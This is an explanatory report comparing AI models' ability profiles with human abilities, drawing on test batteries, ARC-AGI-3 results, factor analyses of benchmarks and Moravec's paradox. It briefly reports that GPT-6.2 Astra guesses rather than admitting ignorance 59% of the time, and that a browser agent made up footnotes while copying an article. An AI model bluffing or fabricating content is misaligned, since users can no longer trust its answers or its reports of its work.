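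The total is also an arithmetic mean, so a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total of zero because its memory score is zero. Which average is fairer depends on whether the system can use its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a weakness without removing it. Their main example is a model that can't form lasting memories but can take in a huge amount of text at once, so users can give it a project's whole history each time. GPT-6 Astra takes this workaround further. OpenAI reports that it scores 96% to 100% on a test of retrieving details from texts of up to a million tokens (short pieces of words). In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can also keep notes and search its earlier work when it runs out of room for more text.

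A person with a poor memory who keeps a good diary may do perfectly well at work, so it is not obvious that a similar workaround, or contortion, should count against an AI system. But a diary is not much help in learning to play the violin. The objection to contortions is strongest for skills like this, which improve gradually with practice and where there may be nothing useful to write down.

The second battery is still a plan. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a framework from Google DeepMind with ten faculties. Eight are basic:

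- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and self-restraint

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list leaves out speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware.

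Their main improvement is the human baseline. They propose giving the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of these people that a system beats on each faculty. They would keep the test questions private so that they couldn't appear in training data, and outsiders would check the results.

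They would also test the whole system, including built-in tools, and judge it by what it can do, regardless of how. A model that searched its own notes could therefore get credit for memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues might not give it that credit.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings. This is a much higher bar than matching a typical person, and most people would fail it because human abilities are uneven too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If each pair correlated at 0.3 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one in 28 would be.

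So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only of hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues scored real models, but against a description of what educated adults can do rather than the results of a representative sample. Nobody has yet published a profile that compares a leading model with a large group of ordinary adults on the same broad set of tasks. Such a profile would best answer the question in this report's title.

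### What human test batteries miss

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it largely misses skills that everyone has. A theory built this way is likely to cover vocabulary and mental arithmetic in detail, but not the knowledge that a cup will fall if you let go of it. Yet an AI system may lack a skill that all adults share.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about hiring in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Employers test applicants only for the skills that distinguish one adult from another, because they can assume that nearly all applicants can perceive a room, follow a conversation and remember what they did that morning. They can't assume that AI systems share a similar set of basic abilities.

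Test batteries based on human abilities can also miss abilities that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues think AI systems are likely to have some mental processes with no human counterpart, and Morris and colleagues warn that a list of human abilities may lead researchers to overlook them. One such ability is reading a million tokens and then finding one detail. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery can count this only as very good working memory, for at most 10 points. A profile drawn from such a battery will therefore tend to make a system look more human than it is, at least at the top end.

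High scores can also mislead. A person who passes a test of understanding other people's beliefs can usually understand them in daily life. But a model's training data may contain hundreds of similar stories, and Prunty and colleagues argue that the model could pass by recognising the pattern and then fail in a new situation. This is a good reason for private tests, though it casts doubt only on high scores, and a low score on a question that most adults find easy is harder to dismiss.

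### Tests borrowed from animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't ask their subjects to explain their answers or assume much about what they already know. Their methods are therefore a natural source of tests for the skills that test batteries for adults leave out. The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated arena in which an agent has to find food, for example by going round a barrier or remembering where the food disappeared.

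*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris et al., 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI agents. The agents were about as good as the children at simple navigation but worse at detours and at tracking hidden objects. Both groups did badly on tasks that required a tool. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf et al., 2024) tested language models in the same environment. The models completed some of the tasks, but children did better.

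These systems are too old to show how today's models would do, but they show that the comparison is possible and that the order of difficulty was different for machines. The agents found it harder to go around a barrier than to cross a room, whereas for a ten-year-old the first is almost as easy as the second.

Prunty and colleagues looked for the same kind of basic skill in more recent language models without using an arena. They took 19,535 questions from existing tests and had two AI models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of various abilities. They compare this to recording the height of the bar in a high-jump contest. You can estimate how high an athlete can jump if you know the height of each bar and whether they cleared it, but not if you know only that they cleared 85% of their jumps.

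The researchers started with 18 abilities, dropped two because the raters disagreed about them, and merged the rest into eight. The averages below are for six models from Google and OpenAI. Accuracy for each ability covers all the questions that require it to some degree.

| | Accuracy | Estimated level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
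| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Combining and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Reasoning about means and ends | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

Overall, the six models were weakest at object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight, which babies begin to show in their first year. They did only slightly better at planning. All six had similar strengths and weaknesses, and scores varied far more between abilities than between models.

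Accuracy was nearly the same for factual knowledge and planning, but their estimated levels are 3.6 apart. The difference comes from a statistical model used to estimate which demands made the questions hard. Nearly every question requires both abilities, so the result depends heavily on how the two are assumed to combine. Prunty and colleagues chose a formula in which the weakest ability matters most but strengths can still help a little. The method worked well on simulated systems, but these followed the same formula, so this check can't show whether real AI systems do.

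The estimate for object permanence is the least certain, because only 36% of the questions required it and the method did not separate it well from other abilities. The estimate for factual knowledge is also uncertain, because it is above the level that any question in the set could test directly.

Prunty and colleagues also had no human baseline. They wrote the rating scale so that most adults would meet a demand of level 1 and only a small minority would meet level 5, but they did not check this with people. Level 4 for one ability may not be equivalent to level 4 for another. We can't convert these levels into standard deviations from the human average, and a person tested in the same way might also score much higher on one ability than on another.

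Most of the six models were small or old, and the results for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggest that the pattern can change. It scored 4.25 for planning, while the next best model scored 2.37. Gemini's object permanence and reasoning about means and ends remained weak.

### Scores without a human to compare

GPT-6 Astra has one of the fullest sets of published results of any model. OpenAI's launch table compares it with five other models on around 40 tests, but has no column for human scores. Here are a few of the results, with human scores added from other sources.

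| | GPT-6 Astra | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 98.5% | 64.2% on average |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% | Not given |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in many steps) | 59.3% | Not given |
| Everyday images and clips | 53.6% | 93.1% for twenty annotators |
| AutomationBench (automating office work) | 41.4% | Not given |

The percentages in the first column don't show how far a system is from human level, so they can't be read as a profile with mathematics near the top and office work near the bottom. Measuring that distance also requires the average and spread of human scores on each test. If office workers averaged 30% on AutomationBench with a standard deviation of 6 points, Astra's published score would be almost two standard deviations above their average. If they averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same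 score would be six standard deviations below it.

A score of about 57% can be above or below human level, depending on the test. GPT-5 got 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, which is well below human level because an educated adult should by definition get 100%. Astra got 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which is almost certainly far above human level because the specialist questions cover so many fields that hardly anyone could answer more than a few. Astra also got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, but OpenAI gives no human score for it, so nobody can tell how that result compares.

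Astra's results are very uneven on tests that have a human score. By Morris and colleagues' method, its ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.5 standard deviations above the average person's, though people and models may not have done exactly the same puzzles. On everyday images and clips, it is about 40 percentage points below the human score. Either result could appear in a profile under "visual reasoning", so whether that entry was a strength or a weakness would depend on which test the author picked.

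A different mistake is to combine results from several systems into one profile. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released the proof within days of its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying that AGI had arrived. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it, so the discovery belongs in the internal model's profile.

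### Astra against 500 people

The best comparison between a leading model and ordinary people comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games require no language and no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as what an object is, so neither the model nor the people should benefit from education.

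ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its human baseline for each level of each game was the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. With OpenAI's own set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

The choice of baseline affects how impressive Astra's result is. Each level's median excludes people who gave up, so Astra was compared with those who succeeded, who were probably better than average. The median is still an easier standard than the one ARC Prize originally used, which was the second-best person on each level. It is also fairer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the best possible result. ARC Prize also reports that humans can solve every game, but this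 doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

The set-up matters even more. Astra scored 99.9% rather than 62.7% because OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, while the standard version preserved only its notes. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that used the notes-only version. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. In OpenAI's set-up, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort turned off, 34 points more than with maximum effort and notes alone.

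The 99.9% version is the fairer comparison because it more closely matches the conditions people were tested under. They had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking, and OpenAI's software lets Astra do roughly the same. ARC Prize still wants future systems to succeed with notes alone, partly because everyone's models can then use the same software.

The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so that amount would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games. Astra has reached the human baseline on this test if cost is ignored, but this comparison doesn't show that it can do so as cheaply as people can.

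The speed of this change is most relevant to the path of AI progress. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. The best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, got 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was far ahead at planning in Prunty and colleagues' study, scored close to zero. By early September, Astra had passed the median human on nearly every level, so the crossing time for this skill was about six months or less.

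ARC Prize found that once a model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This was closer to a sudden jump than to the long period ARC Prize had expected, in which models would solve the games but need many more actions than people. If other skills develop this way, AI will spend very little time near the human level on each, and many skills are less likely to be there at once. But these games are small and closed, with fixed rules and no chance events, and ARC Prize says that Astra's success on them is not proof of AGI.

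### The models of November 2026

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Astra's score with OpenAI's own set-up rose from 99.9%, and the test can't measure any further improvement with that set-up.

Other tests show that GPT-6.2 Astra did not improve evenly over GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) scores it five points higher on a combined index but finds no improvement in programming. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the combined index but lost three in programming, mainly because it left out important facts when answering questions about code. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra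 gained 9 percentage points on a test of scientific research tasks and 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the combined index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It beats GPT-6.2 Astra on factual knowledge and a set of hard physics problems, while Astra is better at building 3D scenes and basic robotics tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60 on the index, but its strengths and weaknesses can't be determined from that overall score.

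Users might not notice some of these differences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which has 59 points on the same index. The extra ability shows up in long or difficult tasks. For this reason, Morris and colleagues distinguish the jaggedness that tests measure from the jaggedness that users experience, and suggest comparing the two.

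These models are also compared only with one another. For instance, Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. That may well be a severe weakness, but people bluff too. To find out whether the model differs from people in this respect, someone would have to ask a few hundred adults the same questions and count how often they admit that they don't know.

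## Whether AI abilities rise together across models

People who do best at one skill also tend to do best at others. Comparing AI models only with one another can still show whether the same is true of them. If it is, a forecaster could predict progress in one skill from progress in another.

### One number for many tests

Epoch AI's capabilities index relies on this pattern. It assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark (a standard test for AI) has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

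score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the scores at once, so it can compare models that took different benchmarks. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online critique of such scales, points out that the S-shaped curve determines how far apart the models are. Another curve might fit the scores just as well and space the models differently. This is a problem for measuring the speed of progress, but changing the curve hardly changes the order of the models, which is what matters for whether abilities rise together.

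Epoch AI also compared how models ranked on every pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in programming. The individual correlations are rough, because some pairs may have only five models in common.

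Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the index's data in which the first component captured about half of the variance. That share would be about 75% if every pair of 17 benchmarks correlated at 0.73. The two analyses used different benchmarks and methods, so the figures don't contradict each other. The principal component analysis also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

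The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer, and low if they were good at understanding video or solving very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest all came from OpenAI. Fable 5.1 leads Astra on software engineering but trails it on mathematics, which fits the same pattern.

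Earlier studies disagreed about how many factors underlie AI abilities. In 2023, Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests in 2024 and found one general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. The number of factors found depends partly on how researchers decide which ones are too weak to keep.

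More recent data favour a single dominant dimension. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the 96 entries on a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Some entries are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so there are fewer than 96 separate models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

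### Why the scores rise together

Epoch AI considers two explanations for why abilities rise together across models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

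Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, though such training might improve other skills too. In a contingent world, abilities would rise together only while developers kept paying for each one. A skill that nobody paid for or tested could fall far behind without affecting the published correlations.

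Release dates also raise the correlations, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose release date accounts for half of the variation in each of 12 benchmarks and nothing else connects them. Every pair would then correlate at 0.5, and the first component would explain

(1 + 11 × 0.5) / 12 = 54%

of the variance. As Epoch AI notes, almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

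Zhu corrected for this by removing the part of each score that release date could predict. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. In a three-factor analysis, this correction cut that factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Much of this general factor therefore remains among models released at similar times.

Researchers should remove the shared trend when they want to know whether improving a model's mathematics also improves its programming, because separate work on each skill could have produced the trend. They should keep it when forecasting whether both skills will improve over the next three years, since the trend is what they want to predict.

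Developers also train for the benchmarks. If they all target the same popular tests, scores on those tests will rise together even if the underlying skills don't. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make its index too high for some models, and says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, target benchmarks more aggressively.

The choice of benchmarks hides some differences too. If every model scores 0% on a test, or every model scores 100%, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Benchmark designers therefore favour tests that separate current models. The ADeLe Team, which rates test questions by the abilities needed to answer them, points out that factor analysis also misses any ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, can't store long-term memories, so an analysis of models like them would show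 no factor for that ability.

A single number also misses some of the variation that the benchmarks do capture. Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks based on professional or multi-step work, three factors predicted better than one, but the improvement was only about 4% of the variance. When Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, one general factor did better.

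### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer looked at how the general factor has changed over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though 58% of the scores are missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

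The first component explained 90% of the variance in these scores, or 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. Krakauer then analysed each period separately. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from April to September 2024. For the four models from the last period, which began in September 2024, an analysis using only four benchmarks gave 64%.

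Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been training ever larger models of a similar kind, but then some turned to models that reason at length before answering, and others to programming. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Seven models are very few for this kind of analysis, and four are too few to test for a second factor. In every period with enough models for that test, Krakauer found only one significant factor.

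Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs, such as between knowledge and programming. After subtracting the general factor from the scores on the five core benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. However, we should expect roughly this result even without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so subtracting the general factor is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. With k tests whose remaining scores vary equally, the average correlation has to be

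−1 / (k − 1),

which is −0.25 for five tests.

There is better evidence that leading models differ in more ways than the full range of models suggests. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculated an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated and equals the number of benchmarks if they are all uncorrelated. On 12 benchmarks, it was 2.11 for all 295 models and 4.80 for the better half. On another set of six benchmarks, it rose from 1.88 to 2.86.

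Part of this rise is automatic, because Wang picked the better half by average score, which leaves less variation in general ability and makes other differences more visible. Similarly, height explains less about who wins among professional basketball players than among the general public. But forecasters mostly care about the leading models, so they shouldn't assume that the very strong correlations across all models also hold among the leading ones.

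### General ability and specialised training

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample in *AI Cartography*, with over 4,000 open models tested on six benchmarks. They analysed answers to individual questions and compared six possible structures for the models' abilities, from a single general ability to a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark. They preferred a structure with a general ability plus a specific ability for each benchmark.

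This structure predicted answers that had been held back better than a single general ability did, scoring 0.95 compared with 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it couldn't explain why results on different benchmarks were correlated.

The general ability rose strongly and consistently with model size. After Hardy and colleagues accounted for this general ability, size made little difference to five of the six specific abilities. The exception was a test of broad knowledge, on which larger models had an extra advantage.

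Training choices had more effect on the specific abilities. Models tuned to follow instructions had, as expected, a much higher specific ability on the instruction-following benchmark. Their specific ability tended to be lower on a benchmark of less rule-based reasoning, though this result was much less consistent. Size thus seems to raise most skills together, while training choices determine where a model is unusually strong or weak.

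Many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The analysis accounted for differences between the people and organisations that submitted models, which should reduce this problem. We can't infer from this analysis whether the same structure holds for leading closed models such as Astra.

### Correlated abilities and human-like abilities

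Even a perfect general factor would not show that AI is developing a human-like profile. Here are three invented models, with scores in standard deviations above or below the average adult.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Everyday scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Current model | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Newer model | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Average adult | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three models, every pair of skills correlates perfectly, and a single dimension explains all the variation. Yet all three share a non-human pattern, with mathematics far ahead of everyday scenes. The gap grows from 5 to 7 standard deviations. If the trend continues, the models will match the average adult on everyday scenes when they are 10 standard deviations above average in mathematics and 9 above in programming.

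Adding 5 to each model's score on everyday scenes would give the newer model scores of 4, 3 and 2, a much more human-like profile, but would not change any of the correlations.

A group of models can also have very human-like profiles without having a general factor. This would happen if every model scored within half a standard deviation of the average adult on every skill, and the small differences between models were unrelated across skills.

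A strong general factor therefore helps forecast one skill from another. A forecaster who learned that the next model would score 6 in mathematics could predict a score of −2 on everyday scenes, as long as the relationship held. But the factor is no reason to expect both skills to be near human level at the same time.

The ADeLe Team call it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying capabilities and are also jagged. The table shows that both can be true if jaggedness is measured against people. Their objection is stronger if "jagged" means that models have different strengths from one another, because a single underlying capability would allow little such variation.

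Real models' abilities can also rise together without the models becoming more human-like. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. The first component explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. But larger models were not consistently closer to people. On seven of the tasks, more than 70% of the models were over one human standard deviation from the human average on the main measure.

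In one task, the models had to name the colour of a word and ignore its meaning. When the two conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The nine largest models were much closer to people. In another task, the models had to say whether a letter matched the one two steps earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, while the models did so for 33%. The largest models did no better.

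The tasks also correlated with one another differently among models than among people. Accuracy on the colour task and at repeating lists of digits correlated at 0.44 among the models but only 0.06 among people. These comparisons are imperfect, because the people did the original tasks and the models did text versions. Hou and colleagues also tested no closed models, and most of the models had to answer without reasoning first.

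### The same questions for people and models

To find out whether AI develops in a human-like way, researchers need to analyse people and models together and check whether the same tasks are hard for both. A person and a model may both get 60% on a test but fail different questions. The 2025 position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* argues that comparing human and model scores is valid only if the test measures the same thing in both groups, a condition psychologists call *measurement invariance*.

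The evidence so far is mixed. *HUME* (2025) compared people and language models on 19 text tasks and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores, so tasks that were hard for people were often hard for models too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared how hard individual questions were for models with human measures of difficulty, and found little or no positive correlation in most of its datasets.

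*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles, each with answers from three people. Models generally did better on puzzles that more of the people had solved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. A much better solver would get many of these right even if it found the same puzzles hard as people did, so this result doesn't show that the model found different ones hard.

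Models also have trouble judging what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of question difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual difficulty for students, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Stronger models tended to agree with one another but not with the students. These results measure how well models judge other people's difficulties, so they are only indirect evidence about which questions the models themselves would get wrong.

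*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) analysed people and AI systems together, using over 300,000 quiz answers from 155 experienced trivia players and about 70 AI systems to estimate everyone's level on the same five skills. The players were better at working out an answer from indirect clues, while the largest models were better at recalling specific people and events. The strongest systems tested were models such as GPT-4 Turbo, so the gap may have changed since. Still, this kind of analysis could reveal a human-like profile if one existed.

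In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index in a similar way, adding nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. A single scale didn't work, because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers therefore rated each model and group on four skills, and gave each benchmark its own mix of the four. This version was much better than the single scale at predicting scores that the researchers had left out.

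On scientific knowledge, the leading models were above every human group, and models had been ahead of people since 2023. On long practical tasks, such as software projects, they were about level with skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above average adults but still below experts, and the trend suggested that they would pass the best people around mid-2028. The fourth skill, answering older kinds of test question, is of little use for judging current models because none of the leading ones had taken those tests. Even on these broad skills, the dates when models pass people could therefore be five years apart, depending on which people serve as the baseline.

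These estimates are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the researchers had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as average adults at every skill. In four of their ten runs, the leading models came out worse than the average adult at abstract puzzles. The analysis also came just before GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98.5% on one of the main puzzle tests, so AI may pass the best people at these puzzles much sooner than the trend suggested.

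## The order of AI achievements and the record in real work

The crossing times for narrower skills are much further apart than those for the four broad skills in the extended version of Epoch AI's index. AI is still behind on some narrower skills that people learn very young. The ages below are rough.

| Skill | Human baseline | AI reached it | People learn it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | World champion | 1997 | Rules from about 6 |
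| Sorting photographs | A trained person | 2015 | Common objects by 2 or 3 |
| Go | Top professional | 2016 | Rules from about 6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Gold medallists | 2025 | Late teens, very few people |
| Research mathematics | Specialists | 2026 | Twenties, very few people |
| Understanding everyday scenes | Attentive adults | Not yet | Mostly before school |
| Tidying an unfamiliar home | Average adult | Probably not yet | By about 10 |
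| Completing freelance projects alone | Paid professionals | Only a minority of projects | Adulthood |

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2015 programs began to make fewer mistakes than a trained person on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The following year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

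Research mathematics followed in 2026. OpenAI produced proofs on the Navier–Stokes problem and on the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the equations of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) puts the Yang–Mills proof at 1,147 pages. In November Anthropic posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem in computer science. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that Anthropic credits it to a Claude model.

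Housework is the least certain entry. By 2025 robots could tidy kitchens in homes they had not been in before, but they were slow and often made mistakes. No well-known contest compares them with people.

Children learn these things in a very different order. They recognise familiar objects in their first year, start walking and talking at around one, and can follow most everyday scenes before they start school. They learn chess and proofs later, if at all. AI beat the world chess champion 18 years before it could sort photographs as well as a trained person, and it was proving research theorems while still often misjudging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Sorting the photographs takes more than a toddler's skill, though, because ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog that many adults couldn't name.

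Within a single subject, AI has progressed in an order closer to the human one. Models could solve most school word problems by about 2023, olympiad problems by 2025 and research problems by 2026, and a mathematician learns them in the same order. The order differs mainly between subjects. A child has to see a chessboard and handle the pieces before playing a game, but Deep Blue needed neither skill, because a member of IBM's team sat at the board and moved the pieces for it. So even if people always learn one skill before another, an AI may not need them in that order.

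### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could already match adults at draughts and on intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and movement of a one-year-old was very hard. People now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people may be quite bad at it and therefore easy to beat. This explains chess well but language less well. Language is also recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers could not hold a fluent conversation until about 25 years after they beat the world chess champion.

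Another explanation is that people notice only the thinking that takes effort. They can explain a chess plan but not how they recognise a cup. This mattered a great deal when programmers had to write the rules a computer followed. It matters less now that systems learn from examples, which is how they became good at sorting photographs.

More recently, Mineault and colleagues have suggested that AI is best at what people record most fully, which would explain why reading came before folding laundry. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho found a similar pattern in office work and suggested that pay and ease of grading help explain it.

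Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI, including rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters and writing a newsletter article. He found the article easier than the website but expected AI to master the website first. He pointed out that the United States has around 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. If we multiply jobs by salaries, software is worth about nine times as much. It is also easier to tell whether a program works than whether an article is good, so developers can train AI more directly on programming.

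The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two tedious hours. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying and pasting the text. OpenAI's Atlas browser copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes. This example is from February 2026 and may already be out of date. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

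The paradox may also arise partly from which tasks people discuss. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting the weather two months ahead is hard for both. These cases don't seem paradoxical, so people rarely mention them. Across all tasks, those that are harder for people might well tend to be harder for machines too, as the correlation of 0.52 in *HUME* suggests for text tasks.

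Some of Moravec's examples no longer hold. Computers recognise faces and speech very well, robots can walk over rough ground, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Perception as a whole is no longer a good example of something machines can't do. The paradox still holds for understanding an ordinary scene and probably for using hands in a cluttered room. There is also far more support than in 1988 for its other half, that machines can excel at what people find intellectually hard.

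The order of achievements also reflects what developers chose to attempt. Chess and Go attracted them partly because a win is easy to recognise and there are human champions to measure against. But choice can't explain everything, because some skills came late even though many people were working on them. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already working on computer vision in the 1960s, and companies have since spent enormous sums on robots and self-driving cars.

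### How long machines take to cross the human range

Human ability is a range, and a machine can spend a long time inside it. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) asks how long AI would take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. Grace found that the similar size of Einstein's brain and other people's doesn't imply in any simple way that AI would take hardly any time, although this is a common argument. Grace looked at the record of past progress instead.

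AI Impacts, the project Grace wrote for, later estimated these times for several skills. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to clearly superhuman play, from the late 1950s to the mid-2000s. The end date is later than 1997 because Kasparov lost that year's match by only one point, and top players still drew matches with computers in the early 2000s. Go programs took more than 30 years, ending in 2017. Programs that sort photographs took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, ending in 2015.

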